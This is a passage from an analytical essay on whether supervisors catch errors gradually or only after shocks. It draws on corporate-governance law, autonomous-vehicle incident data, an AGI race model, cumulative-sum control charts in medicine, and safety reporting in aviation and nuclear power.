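
The law professor Roberta Romano thinks shocks tend to produce bad laws. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she examined the law Congress passed in July 2002 after the scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Among other things, the law stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and required boards' audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors.

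Romano found little support for several of these rules in the research available at the time. For instance, most studies hadn't found that auditors who also sold consulting services did worse audits. Supporters had proposed some of the ideas years earlier, and Congress adopted them in a hurry with an election approaching. On her account, the crisis removed political resistance to the proposals without showing that they would work.

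The Andersen study suggests a partial defence of the new law. Dyck and his colleagues estimated that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, at a total cost of $254 billion in 2004. Complying with it cost about $20 billion a year, so the law would pay for itself if it reduced the share of companies committing fraud by about one percentage point. That would be difficult but possible for a law aimed at fraud. The calculation doesn't show that the law achieved this, or that each of its rules was worth having.

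The harm done by haste also depends on what would have happened without the rushed law. If Congress would have passed a careful one two years later, haste did a lot of harm. But if public attention would have moved on and left the old rules in place, the alternative was no new law. Romano later proposed, in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), that crisis laws expire after a few years unless legislators review and renew them. Congress could then act while reform was politically possible and judge the results after the panic had passed.

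If people forget a disaster after five years, a law that expires in the sixth will come up for renewal when its supporters are least active and the companies it restrains still have reason to oppose it. A compulsory review that leaves the law in force by default would avoid this problem, but it would give legislators less reason to take the review seriously.

### Seventeen events in autonomous driving

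Driverless cars offer a newer test of whether shocks change an industry. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared media-reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles in the six months before and after each of 17 events: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. None of the 17 changes in reported incidents was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

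| Date | Event | Change in reported incidents, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Fatal crash of a Tesla using Autopilot | +0.84 |
| September 2016 | First US federal policy on automated vehicles | −1.17 |
| September 2017 | Second federal policy | +1.97 |
| March 2018 | Fatal crash of an Uber test car, after which Uber suspended testing | −0.68 |
| March 2022 | Waymo's driverless service in San Francisco | +0.37 |
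| October 2023 | Cruise paused its operations | +0.37 |

The study could hardly have detected an effect even if a crash had stopped incidents completely, so its results don't show that the events had no effect. There were only 75 incidents in 128 months, or about 3.5 in an average half-year. If incidents stopped after a crash, the researchers might be comparing four incidents before it with none afterwards. A split at least that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight if nothing had really changed, which isn't significant even for a single test.

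Media reports are also a poor measure of safety. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision, and these official counts barely correlated with the media counts (0.12). When Cruise paused its operations, its officially recorded collisions fell to nearly zero, but media-reported incidents rose because the story was in the news.

Abraham and colleagues interpret the lack of significant effects as a sign that the industry responds quickly. Uber stopped testing within days of its fatal crash, so the six months after the crash contain both the shock and the response. Uber may have responded quickly, but a null result this weak can't show that the industry does. A better test would divide the number of mandatory collision reports by miles driven, so that a company that parks its cars doesn't appear to have made them safer.

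The comparison with deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings made with AI, is more useful for understanding correction, because a shock can lead to correction only if someone is able to make the change. A regulator can suspend a car company's permit, but nobody can recall software that thousands of anonymous people have already copied. Abraham and colleagues adjusted the count of reported deepfake incidents for media attention and the availability of deepfake software. The adjusted level rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months of their data. Their one encouraging result was a significant fall after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but it deserves caution because only about one incident was reported every five months at that time.

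### Why a warning might not slow a race

Sometimes the people who could stop have a reason to continue. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The winner takes almost the whole prize, but both suffer if the system goes catastrophically wrong. Tan concludes that "warning shots", disasters that don't threaten humanity's existence, won't slow such a race.

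A simplified version shows why. Let *V* be the value of winning, *p* the chance that deploying the system causes a catastrophe, and *D* the harm the catastrophe does to each rival. A player who deploys first can expect

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*

A player who waits while the other deploys gets none of the prize but still faces the catastrophe, so the expected result is −*pD*. Deploying first is better by (1 − *p*)*V*. The harm *D* cancels out of the difference, so making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change the decision.

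Suppose *V* is 100, *p* is 10% and *D* is 1,000. Deploying first is worth 90 − 100 = −10, and letting the rival go first is worth −100. Each player therefore races, although both would do better if nobody deployed, since each would then get 0. If a warning shot convinces them that *D* is 2,000, the two values fall to −110 and −200, but deploying first is still better by 90.

The conclusion depends on the rival deploying regardless. If each player believes that the other will wait, the choice is between −10 and 0, so waiting is better and a greater *D* does discourage deployment. Tan acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which both sides can stably cooperate if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes players before a race starts, while his describes a race already under way.

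That reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a shock could return the players to something like the earlier situation. A disaster that both sides see at the same time might convince each that the other now wants to stop, particularly if they can check. Both might also learn that *p* is higher than they thought. In the example, raising *p* from 10% to 60% cuts the advantage of deploying first from 90 to 40, so some temptation remains.

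A shock that doesn't deter the racers directly could still slow them by leading to new rules. Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm, or requiring the winner to share the prize. Either measure would reduce what the rivals gain by rushing. Such rules are hard to pass in ordinary times, but a warning shot might make them politically possible, as the Exxon Valdez spill did for the law on oil pollution.

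Uber's decision to stop testing driverless cars in 2018 fits this version of the argument. Uber stopped even though it was competing with other developers, but the lawsuits, investigations and damage to its reputation fell mainly on Uber. The harm therefore didn't cancel out across competitors, unlike the harm from the shared catastrophe in Tan's model.

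## Detecting slow drift by adding up small deviations

An alert supervisor who is ready to act can still miss drift. Suppose a school fridge's morning temperature normally averages 4°C, with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. Then the door seal starts to leak, and the fridge runs slightly warm. A cook who checks the thermometer every morning but considers only that day's reading will accept 4.8°C one day and 4.6°C the next, because a fridge with an intact seal sometimes reaches those temperatures. But a fridge with an intact seal would hardly ever stay that warm for most of a week.

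### Two rules for raising an alarm

Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer at Bell Laboratories, devised the standard way of judging single readings in the 1920s. Under his rule, an inspector raises the alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations from the target, which for the fridge means below 2.5°C or above 5.5°C. The limits are deliberately wide. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* (Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues, 2001) explains that every stable process varies, and that people who treat ordinary variation as a fault can make matters worse. For example, a cook who turned the dial after every warm morning would make the temperature swing more.

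E. S. Page published an alternative, the *cumulative sum*, in 1954. Let *x* be the number of standard deviations by which a reading exceeds the target. Each day, the cook subtracts a fixed allowance *k* from *x* and adds the result to a running total *S*, which starts at zero and never goes below it:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. Because of the allowance, the total tends to fall while the fridge is working properly, whereas a plain sum would wander further from zero by chance. The total stops at zero because a long run of cool mornings would otherwise push it so low that a later fault would take longer to detect. To catch a fridge that is too cold, the cook would keep a second total of deviations in the other direction.

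Here is one week with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

| Day | Temperature | *x* | Shewhart alarm? | *S* | Cumulative-sum alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8°C | −0.4 | No | 0 | No |
| 2 | 4.8°C | 1.6 | No | 1.1 | No |
| 3 | 4.2°C | 0.4 | No | 1.0 | No |
| 4 | 5.1°C | 2.2 | No | 2.7 | No |
| 5 | 4.6°C | 1.2 | No | 3.4 | No |
| 6 | 4.8°C | 1.6 | No | 4.5 | No |
| 7 | 5.0°C | 2.0 | No | 6.0 | Yes |

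On day 2, for example, the total is 0 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. By day 7 it has passed 5, although no morning's reading has come close to 5.5°C. Shewhart's rule catches a sudden fault sooner. If the fridge had jumped to 5.7°C on the first morning, that rule would have raised the alarm at once, while the running total would have reached only 2.9.

### How long each rule takes

Statisticians compare such rules by the average number of readings before an alarm. *Using ARL to determine the performance of a control chart*, a page from the statistical software maker JMP, gives these averages for the same *k* and *h*, with both rules set to detect shifts in either direction.

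| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart rule | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Once the average has risen by one standard deviation, a reading crosses Shewhart's limit only if it is more than two standard deviations above the new average. The chance of that is about 2.3%, so a crossing takes 44 readings on average, and earlier readings don't make the next one more likely to cross. The running total rises by about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per reading, so it reaches 5 after about ten readings.

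A supervisor can always catch more errors by accepting more false alarms, but the cumulative sum catches more errors with fewer false alarms, because adding up readings improves sensitivity. If every reading shifts by one standard deviation, the sum of *n* readings shifts by *n* standard deviations, while its random spread grows only by a factor of √*n*. The d′ between a healthy fridge and a faulty one is therefore 1 for a single reading and √10, or about 3.2, for ten.

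Supervisors may therefore react only to shocks partly because of the rule they use. Even a supervisor who follows Shewhart's rule perfectly will take 155 readings to catch a small shift, compared with two for a large one. In *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, Bourazas (2026) shows that Shewhart's rule is itself a cumulative sum with *k* = 3 and *h* = 0. The best *k* is half the size of the shift to be caught, so the rule is ideal for shifts of six standard deviations. Many organisations run Shewhart's rule together with a separate cumulative sum.

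The table probably overstates the advantage for some kinds of drift, because its figures are for an average that shifts once and then stays constant. If the seal keeps getting worse, single readings will eventually cross Shewhart's limit too.

### Bristol and Shipman

Statisticians were able to test these rules on deaths from two British medical scandals. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery in the years up to 1995. Harold Shipman, a general practitioner, murdered more than 200 of his patients over about two decades.

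Surgeons' results are hard to monitor because some patients are much more likely to die than others. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, describes how to allow for this. Each patient's outcome gets a score based on how much more likely that outcome would be if the odds of death had doubled. If a patient had a 10% chance of dying, a death adds 0.60 to the total and survival subtracts 0.10. If the chance was 50%, a death adds only 0.29 and survival subtracts 0.41. A surgeon who takes on the sickest patients therefore doesn't look dangerous just because more of them die.

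Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a close relative of the cumulative sum to both cases. At Bristol, the test could have raised an alarm after publication of the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register, a national record of heart operations. A new surgeon took over children's heart operations there in 1995, and outside authorities acted in 1998, according to Mohammed and colleagues. The warning could therefore have come a few years before the change of surgeon, but not at the start of the problem.

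Mohammed and colleagues drew Shewhart charts from the same kind of register data. They claim the charts could have justified action in 1987. But in their chart for 1984 to 1987, Bristol is within the limits, and a different hospital has the unusually high death rate. Bristol crosses the limit only in the chart for 1991 to March 1995.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the alarm for Shipman could have sounded in 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and on whom they compared him with. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a woman he killed in January 1986, just after the earlier alarm would have sounded. She was the 65th of his 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims, so that alarm would have come too late for dozens of people but before most of the murders. The 1997 alarm would have come a year before police arrested him in 1998.

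Both reanalyses benefit from hindsight, because the researchers already knew which hospital and which doctor to examine. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could have done the calculations at the time. Mohammed and colleagues write that the data in all their case studies were available when the events happened, but Spiegelhalter and Best write that death rates for individual general practitioners had never been available in practice. These accounts probably differ because doctors had signed the death certificates but nobody had sorted them by doctor.

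If so, supervision failed at different steps in the two cases. In Shipman's case, the signs existed but no supervisor was in a position to see the pattern. At Bristol, the figures were in a published register, so supervisors could have detected the problem if they had run the right test, but they would then have had to act on it.

### Eleven innocent doctors

A fairer test of the method includes doctors who did nothing wrong. The Shipman Inquiry commissioned researchers at Imperial College London to calculate cumulative sums for deaths among the patients of 1,009 general practitioners from 1993 to 1999. Spiegelhalter and Best report that 12 doctors, including Shipman, set off the alarm. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures.

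The method flagged a murderer but also raised eleven false alarms. England and Wales had about 27,000 general practitioners, and at the same rate nearly 300 innocent ones would have come under suspicion over the seven years. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend responding to an alarm with a cautious investigation in stages, starting with the quality of the data and the mix of patients.

If false alarms came only from chance, raising the threshold would remove most of them with little delay to true alarms. In Bourazas's tables for a one-directional sum with *k* = 0.5, raising *h* from 4.39 to 5.07 doubles the average time between false alarms, from 500 readings to 1,000. Since a shift of one standard deviation raises the total by 0.5 per reading, the higher threshold delays a true alarm by only about 1.4 readings. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer would delay it by about 14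 readings, which is two weeks for a fridge checked daily and 14 years for a doctor whose figures arrive annually.

Differences between patients were a bigger problem than chance with the 11 doctors. A doctor with many care-home patients has a higher death rate year after year, and a rule designed to find small persistent differences will flag that doctor too. A higher threshold would delay the alarm but wouldn't distinguish the doctor from a murderer. That takes better information about the patients, and the Imperial researchers had very little of it. Even after they adjusted for age, death rates differed more than 30-fold between doctors.

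Adjusting for patients' risk can also change which hospitals are flagged. *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates* compares Shewhart-type charts for heart bypass operations at 27 New York hospitals over ten years. Charts of raw death rates produced 14 alarms and risk-adjusted charts produced 16, but only ten alarms appeared in both.

Runs of bad readings also cause false alarms. The standard calculations assume that each reading is independent of the last, but a flu outbreak can raise deaths for several weeks in a row. In an example from Bourazas, a cumulative sum that should give one false alarm every 200 readings gives one every 38 if each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before.

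### When the target moves

Both rules need a target, and the recent average, the obvious choice, may already contain the error. For example, Mohammed and colleagues judged Shipman against a local death rate that included his own patients. This probably made little difference, because his victims were a small share of the district's deaths, but it would matter a lot in a comparison with his own practice's past.

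Updating the target can hide drift almost completely. Suppose a clinic takes monthly readings and its results get worse by a quarter of a standard deviation every year. With a fixed target, the deviation reaches 0.75 in the third year, and the cumulative sum will probably sound an alarm by the end of the fourth. Now suppose managers reset the target each January to the previous year's average. The deviation then stays at about 0.25 however bad the results become. At that size, the table gives an average delay of 139 readings, or more than 11 years, by which time results have worsened by nearly three standard deviations. (This ignores chance errors in the target, which would set off some alarms sooner.)

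NASA's engineers did something similar when they compared each damaged O-ring with damage they had already accepted. A statistical rule prevents this only if someone sets the target independently and has to justify any change to it. Some changes are justified. For example, if a hospital starts treating sicker patients, keeping the old target will produce false alarms.

### An alarm for maternity units

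In December 2025, England's health service announced a cumulative-sum alarm for all its maternity units, the Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS). It compares each unit's rate of certain serious events with the national rate, and sounds when there is strong evidence that the unit's rate is double the national one. The unit must then do a safety check within eight working days and tell regional and national teams what it has done, according to NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns*.

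The deadline addresses slow responses to known problems, which a better chart alone can't fix. Supervisors had long known that Silicon Valley Bank was poorly prepared for withdrawals, so an earlier alarm might only have lengthened the delay before they acted. The history of MOSS also partly supports the claim that supervision catches errors only after shocks, because the health service built this tool for catching drift on the recommendation of an inquiry into failures at the East Kent maternity units.

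In a retrospective analysis, MOSS would have signalled at East Kent and at three other places that later had serious incidents. As with Shipman, a fair test would also count the units without serious problems where MOSS would have signalled.

Because the system compares each unit with a national rate, it is also poor at detecting errors that every unit shares. Barnes (2026), in *Will the Amos review fix our broken maternity system?*, reports that maternal deaths have risen by a fifth in a decade. If every unit's rate rose by a fifth, each would still be far below double the old national rate, and none would stand out against an updated national rate.

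The MOSS chart returns to zero after the more serious of its two signal levels so that it can pick up a new problem. NHS England's *MOSS chart interpretation guide* (2025) warns that this doesn't mean the old problem has been solved. An executive who looks only at the latest chart could easily assume that it has.

Some bereaved parents doubt the data on maternity care. Tom and Ewa Hender, whose son was stillborn in 2022, told health officials that good national data on maternity harm do not exist, Barnes reports. The government considers its data robust. The Henders were particularly concerned about reviews in which hospitals grade the care they gave babies who died. A hospital can inflate such a grade more easily than it can hide a death, so counting deaths is a safer basis for an alarm. But staff would still have to examine each case to learn whether better care could have prevented the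 death.

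## Industries that improved between disasters

England's maternity units use a cumulative sum to detect gradual declines in care, but the strongest case that human supervision catches errors continuously comes from industries that have improved slowly for decades. Airlines have the longest record of such improvement.

### Fifty years of airline deaths

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures the risk of flying by dividing the number of passengers killed by the number who boarded. In *World Airline Safety*, Barnett (2015) describes this ratio as the chance that the holder of a randomly chosen boarding pass was killed on the flight. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives his latest worldwide figures, which cover accidents and deliberate attacks.

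| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Fall since the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 53% |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 42% |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 52% |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 66% |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 42% |

Air passengers' risk of death worldwide has fallen by about 7% a year, which halves it roughly every decade. The figure for 2018–2022 is the least certain because it covers only five years. One crash in 2022 caused 123 of the 153 passenger deaths during that period in the safer two of the three groups of countries that Barnett compares. In the same period, the risk in the most dangerous group was 36.5 times the risk in the safest.

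The gradual claim predicts a steady fall in risk, but such a fall doesn't prove that airlines learned between disasters. In the 1970s, airliners crashed many times a year worldwide. If investigators drew a lesson from each crash that made flying slightly safer, the risk would fall just as smoothly. Barnett suggests that collision-avoidance equipment, better training and the work of safety agencies all helped, but he didn't test these causes. Some of them followed shocks. For example, Congress made collision-avoidance equipment compulsory after two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986.

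American airlines improved even faster. In the late 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out to cut the fatality rate by 80% from its 1994–96 level by 2007. Barnett (2015) puts the risk of death at 1 in 2.2 million boardings in 1994–96 and 1 in 127 million in 2007–15, a fall of 98%. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the starting years were unusually bad: two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people in total. But even if the underlying risk in 1994–96 was only a third of the recorded rate, it still fell by about 95%.

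### The approach to Dulles

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew thought the controller's approach clearance allowed them to descend at once to 1,800 feet, an altitude meant for a later part of the approach. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

Several people had already noticed the danger. The US Air Force questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967, according to the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1975). In July 1970, TWA wrote to the FAA that pilots and controllers needed to agree on what such a clearance allowed, and called the situation potentially disastrous. That December, the FAA issued a notice telling controllers to guard against the misunderstanding, but cancelled it the following June.

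Six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. They told their company, which in January 1974 had started a reporting programme that promised not to punish pilots. United spoke to FAA staff at the Dulles tower and warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, says United also told the FAA that its crews found the wording of clearances confusing. The NTSB says the airline thought no recommendation to the FAA was necessary. Both accounts may refer to the conversation with the tower.

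The misunderstanding persisted because nobody with the authority to settle it did so, and because pilots at one airline could not learn from pilots at another. Fear of punishment made this worse. Witnesses told the NTSB that it kept pilots and controllers quiet about unsafe conditions.

The FAA set up a national reporting programme in May 1975 and promised leniency to people who used it. AOPA reports that the programme received no reports in six months. Pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to take over. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Having pilots report to NASA instead of the FAA probably explains most of the increase, though NASA also redesigned the programme.

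Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains how pilots report mistakes to NASA. A pilot who has, say, descended too early writes down what happened and why. An expert reads the report, telephones the pilot if anything is unclear, and removes every name. NASA then returns a dated strip from the form, which the pilot can use as proof of reporting. The FAA will not fine or suspend someone for an accidental violation if they reported it within ten days and have had no other violation in the past five years. Crimes and accidents are excluded. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

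### What reports and recordings achieve

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts so far. That is about one alert for every 280 reports, compared with one for every 11 in the first quarter. The change could mean that pilots now report smaller problems, or that many reports describe hazards NASA already knows about. The FAA and others responded to 108 of the first 130 alerts, but a response may not correct anything. NASA says the number of accidents prevented cannot be known.

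Counting reports can't fill this gap. NASA's *ASRS* warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong. In a similar programme that the Air Charter Safety Foundation runs for smaller operators, reported regulatory violations fell from six in January to none in June, but the foundation couldn't say whether pilots were flying better or reporting less (AIN, 2025).

The foundation later compared the mix of reports instead. ACSF (2026) found that altitude errors and close encounters with other aircraft made up 31% to 33% of reports in each of three years, and took this as a sign that the underlying pattern of risk hadn't changed. Even if that's right, the amount of risk could have changed a lot, because the shares would stay the same if every hazard became half as common.

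Airlines can also look for errors that nobody reports. Software checks recordings of ordinary flights and flags problems such as coming in too fast to land safely. Flight Safety Foundation (1998) lists airlines that were already doing this and discusses whether regulators or people suing an airline could obtain the recordings. The method could catch drift early, but its effect on accidents is hard to measure because the airlines that adopted it first were probably more careful in other ways too.

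Sharing what investigators learn has the best evidence of an effect. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that American airlines improved after other companies' accidents as well as their own. This fits poorly with the claim that industries improve gradually, because investigators can share those lessons only after an accident.

People can learn from near misses without an accident, but sometimes even a large number of them doesn't lead to action. In January 2025, an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found 85 occasions in a little over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near that airport had come within about 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other. The records needed to detect this pattern existed before the collision, but nobody had acted on it. In an NTSB simulation,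 a system that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators had made the same mistake, but their reactor was running at low power and they closed off the leak in time. As with the approach to Dulles, the lesson from the first incident never reached the operators who most needed it, those at Three Mile Island.

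American utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980, every utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined. INPO's teams regularly inspect plants and include staff from other utilities, who know the work well and can take good ideas home. These staff also have a reason to be frank, because an accident at a badly run plant would turn the public against all the others. INPO also circulates reports of operating problems, accredits training and helps plants fix recurring faults.

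In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) examined whether nuclear plants became safer. Serious accidents are too rare to compare, so the researchers used unplanned outages. About 70% of these began with a scram, a sudden shutdown that strains the equipment and can turn one fault into several. From 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991, they estimated the risk that a running plant would have to stop, adjusting for the time since refuelling and the length of the last outage. Counting outages per year would have made a plant that was shut down for most of the year look safe.

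Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91. Between the midpoints of these periods, the risk fell by about 4% a year at first and then by about 7% a year. David and colleagues argue that ordinary experience doesn't explain this pattern, because plants usually improve more slowly as they age, and these were entering or well into their second decade. The faster fall in the later period fits the reforms, many of which took years. For instance, American utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988.

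David and colleagues also argue that the reforms probably mattered, since risk fell most at the plants where it had been highest, and inspectors would have concentrated there. Their estimates imply that risk fell by about 60% at the ten worst plants (leaving out one that never reopened during the study) and by about 30% at the ten best. This is weaker evidence, because some of the worst plants had probably just been unlucky in 1976–79 and some of the best had been lucky. David and colleagues reply that the luckiest plants should then have got worse, but a general improvement would have hidden that. Luck can't explain the fall in average risk across all the plants, though.

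The study has only one period before the accident, so it can't show whether outages were already becoming rarer. It also can't separate the effect of INPO's work from that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which tightened its supervision at the same time. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as the cause of a sudden and permanent increase in regulation. If this is right, the accident's effects lasted much longer than those of a death in a coal mine, which fade within about five years. According to the NRC, unplanned shutdowns fell nearly tenfold between 1985 and 2007.

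Fewer outages don't guarantee that a plant is safe from a rare accident. Before 1979, Three Mile Island's Unit 1 had the lowest outage risk of any plant in the study. It stood next to the reactor that melted and had the same valve flaw.

### Why practice helps most with frequent errors

People who repeat a task usually get better at it, quickly at first and then more slowly. The *learning curve* describes this as

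error rate = *a* × *n*^(−*b*)

where *a* is the error rate at the start, *n* is how many times people have done the task, and *b* is how fast they learn. The same formula describes falling costs.

Suppose a bicycle factory makes wheels in batches of 1,000 and finds 50 faulty ones in the first batch. With *b* = 0.322, each doubling of experience cuts the error rate by 20%, because 2^(−0.322) = 0.8. The tenth batch will have about 24 faulty wheels (50 × 10^(−0.322)), the hundredth about 11 and the thousandth about 5, so the first halving takes nine more batches and the last takes 900.

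The factory's workers can learn because they see dozens of faults, can trace what caused them and soon find out whether a change helped. An airline can't learn this way from its own fatal crashes. If it makes 100,000 flights a year and one flight in five million ends in a fatal crash, it will average one every 50 years. It has an 82% chance of getting through a decade without one. If its risk doubled, the chance would still be 67%, so its managers could tell very little from a crash-free decade about whether safety was improving.

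Industries use incident reports and outage counts to try to learn about rare, serious errors from frequent, minor ones. This works to the extent that the minor errors share their causes with the serious ones. Counting misunderstood clearances is useful because the same misunderstanding can destroy an aircraft. Unit 1's outages revealed little about its valve flaw because the flaw hadn't caused many of them.

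Practice alone is also unlikely to explain the airline series. If boardings grow by 5% a year and the risk falls by 7%, each doubling of total boardings to date cuts the risk by nearly two-thirds. The usual learning-curve reduction in aircraft manufacturing is about 20% per doubling. New equipment and new rules must have accounted for much of the fall in risk, but we can't tell from the learning curve whether a crash prompted them.

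### Crews that look for small failures

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began the research on high reliability organisations by studying organisations that seemed to manage dangerous work with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *Managing the Unexpected* describes what such organisations are supposed to have in common. Their members treat a small lapse as a sign that something larger may be wrong, distrust simple explanations, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do, regardless of rank.

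In a well-known story, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His commanders sent the aircraft already in the air to land bases until the crew found the tool. Although his report had stopped an expensive operation, they held a ceremony the next day to thank him, which showed everyone else on board that they should report their own errors too.

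Researchers chose these organisations for their good records, which makes it hard to tell whether their practices prevent accidents. Suppose 80% of all organisations pay close attention to small failures, and that this makes no difference to safety. Researchers who visit only the accident-free ones will see this practice in 80% of them and may conclude that it prevents accidents. To test that conclusion, they would also have to visit organisations that had accidents and check whether the practice was less common there.

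A clean record may also owe a lot to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined American control of nuclear weapons, which had never led to an accidental detonation or war, and found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth mistook a bear climbing a fence for a saboteur and raised the alarm. The wrong alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off, believing that war had begun. Similarly, a researcher looking for a model reactor in 1978 might have chosen Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, where Unit 2 partially melted down the next year.

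The outage study is a better source on whether management matters, because its 47 plants include good and bad ones. In both the first and last periods, the riskiest plant had more than eight times the outage risk of the safest. Eleven utilities' sites had two or more reactors in the study, and at ten of them outage risk did not differ significantly between reactors. This suggests that how a company runs its plants affects outage risk, although reactors on the same site usually also shared a design and an age. The study doesn't show that good managers differ from bad ones in their attention to small failures.

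### Did disasters create the systems?

NASA's reporting system began after the crash near Dulles, and INPO began after Three Mile Island. Someone who thinks supervision catches errors only after shocks can therefore accept all the evidence of steady improvement and reply that shocks made that improvement possible.

The causal link between the disasters and these safety programmes is well documented. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) recounts that the NTSB recommended an incident reporting system after investigating the Dulles crash, and the FAA set one up in response. The utilities founded INPO in direct response to Three Mile Island. The dates alone would be weak evidence of a link, because in a decade with many crashes, any new safety programme will follow one.

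The idea predated the disasters, however. Reynard traces incident reporting in aviation to the early 1940s and blames its poor results on people's reluctance to admit mistakes to someone who could punish them. United already had a working programme when Flight 514 crashed. The crash made the FAA willing to pay for a national system and, after its first attempt failed, to give up control of it. Officials often put off these first steps of reform until they have to answer for the harm. Once the system exists, a pilot can report the next hazard on a form in a few minutes, without waiting for a fatal crash.

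United's programme comes closest in this history to a system that began without a disaster, but one of the airline's own jets had crashed in Chicago 13 months earlier, and that crash may have prompted it. Manufacturing offers a better example. Shewhart devised his charts at Bell Laboratories to deal with ordinary variation in telephone equipment. The factories produced faulty parts every day and the company paid for each one, so it didn't need a catastrophe to prompt the work.

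The contrast suggests that a shock is needed when errors are rare or mostly harm other people, because a supervisor can then save money for years by not looking for them. Managers have both the evidence and the incentive to start looking without a shock if errors are frequent and harm the organisation making them. However, nuclear outages were frequent and expensive before 1979, and utilities still hadn't set up anything like INPO. Each utility could deal with its own outages, but none had enough reason to organise inspections for the whole industry.

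One shock can also lead many organisations to set up reporting systems. NASA reports that American railways, hospitals, fire services and construction firms have developed their own, as have aviation authorities abroad. Researchers could check how many did so soon after a disaster in their own field. If most did not, organisations can learn to set up such a system from someone else's disaster, just as TWA's pilots could have learned about the approach to Dulles from United's warning.

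## Whether science corrects itself gradually

Checking other people's results is part of every scientist's job, whereas it took a crash for aviation to get a good way of collecting reports of mistakes. So if supervision catches errors continuously anywhere, it should do so in science.

### Rejecting errors and approaching the truth

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) thought that inquiry corrects itself over time. Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, quotes Peirce's defence of induction, by which he meant testing a theory by experiment. He argued that any conclusion may be wrong, but that people who keep applying the same method will correct it.

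The argument works best for sampling. Suppose a sack holds an unknown share of white beans. Someone who draws 100 beans at random will usually get within about 10 percentage points of the true share, and someone who draws 10,000 within about 1 point. But if white beans sink and the person always scoops from the top, more scoops make the estimate more precise but still wrong, which was also the problem with Ben's accounts.

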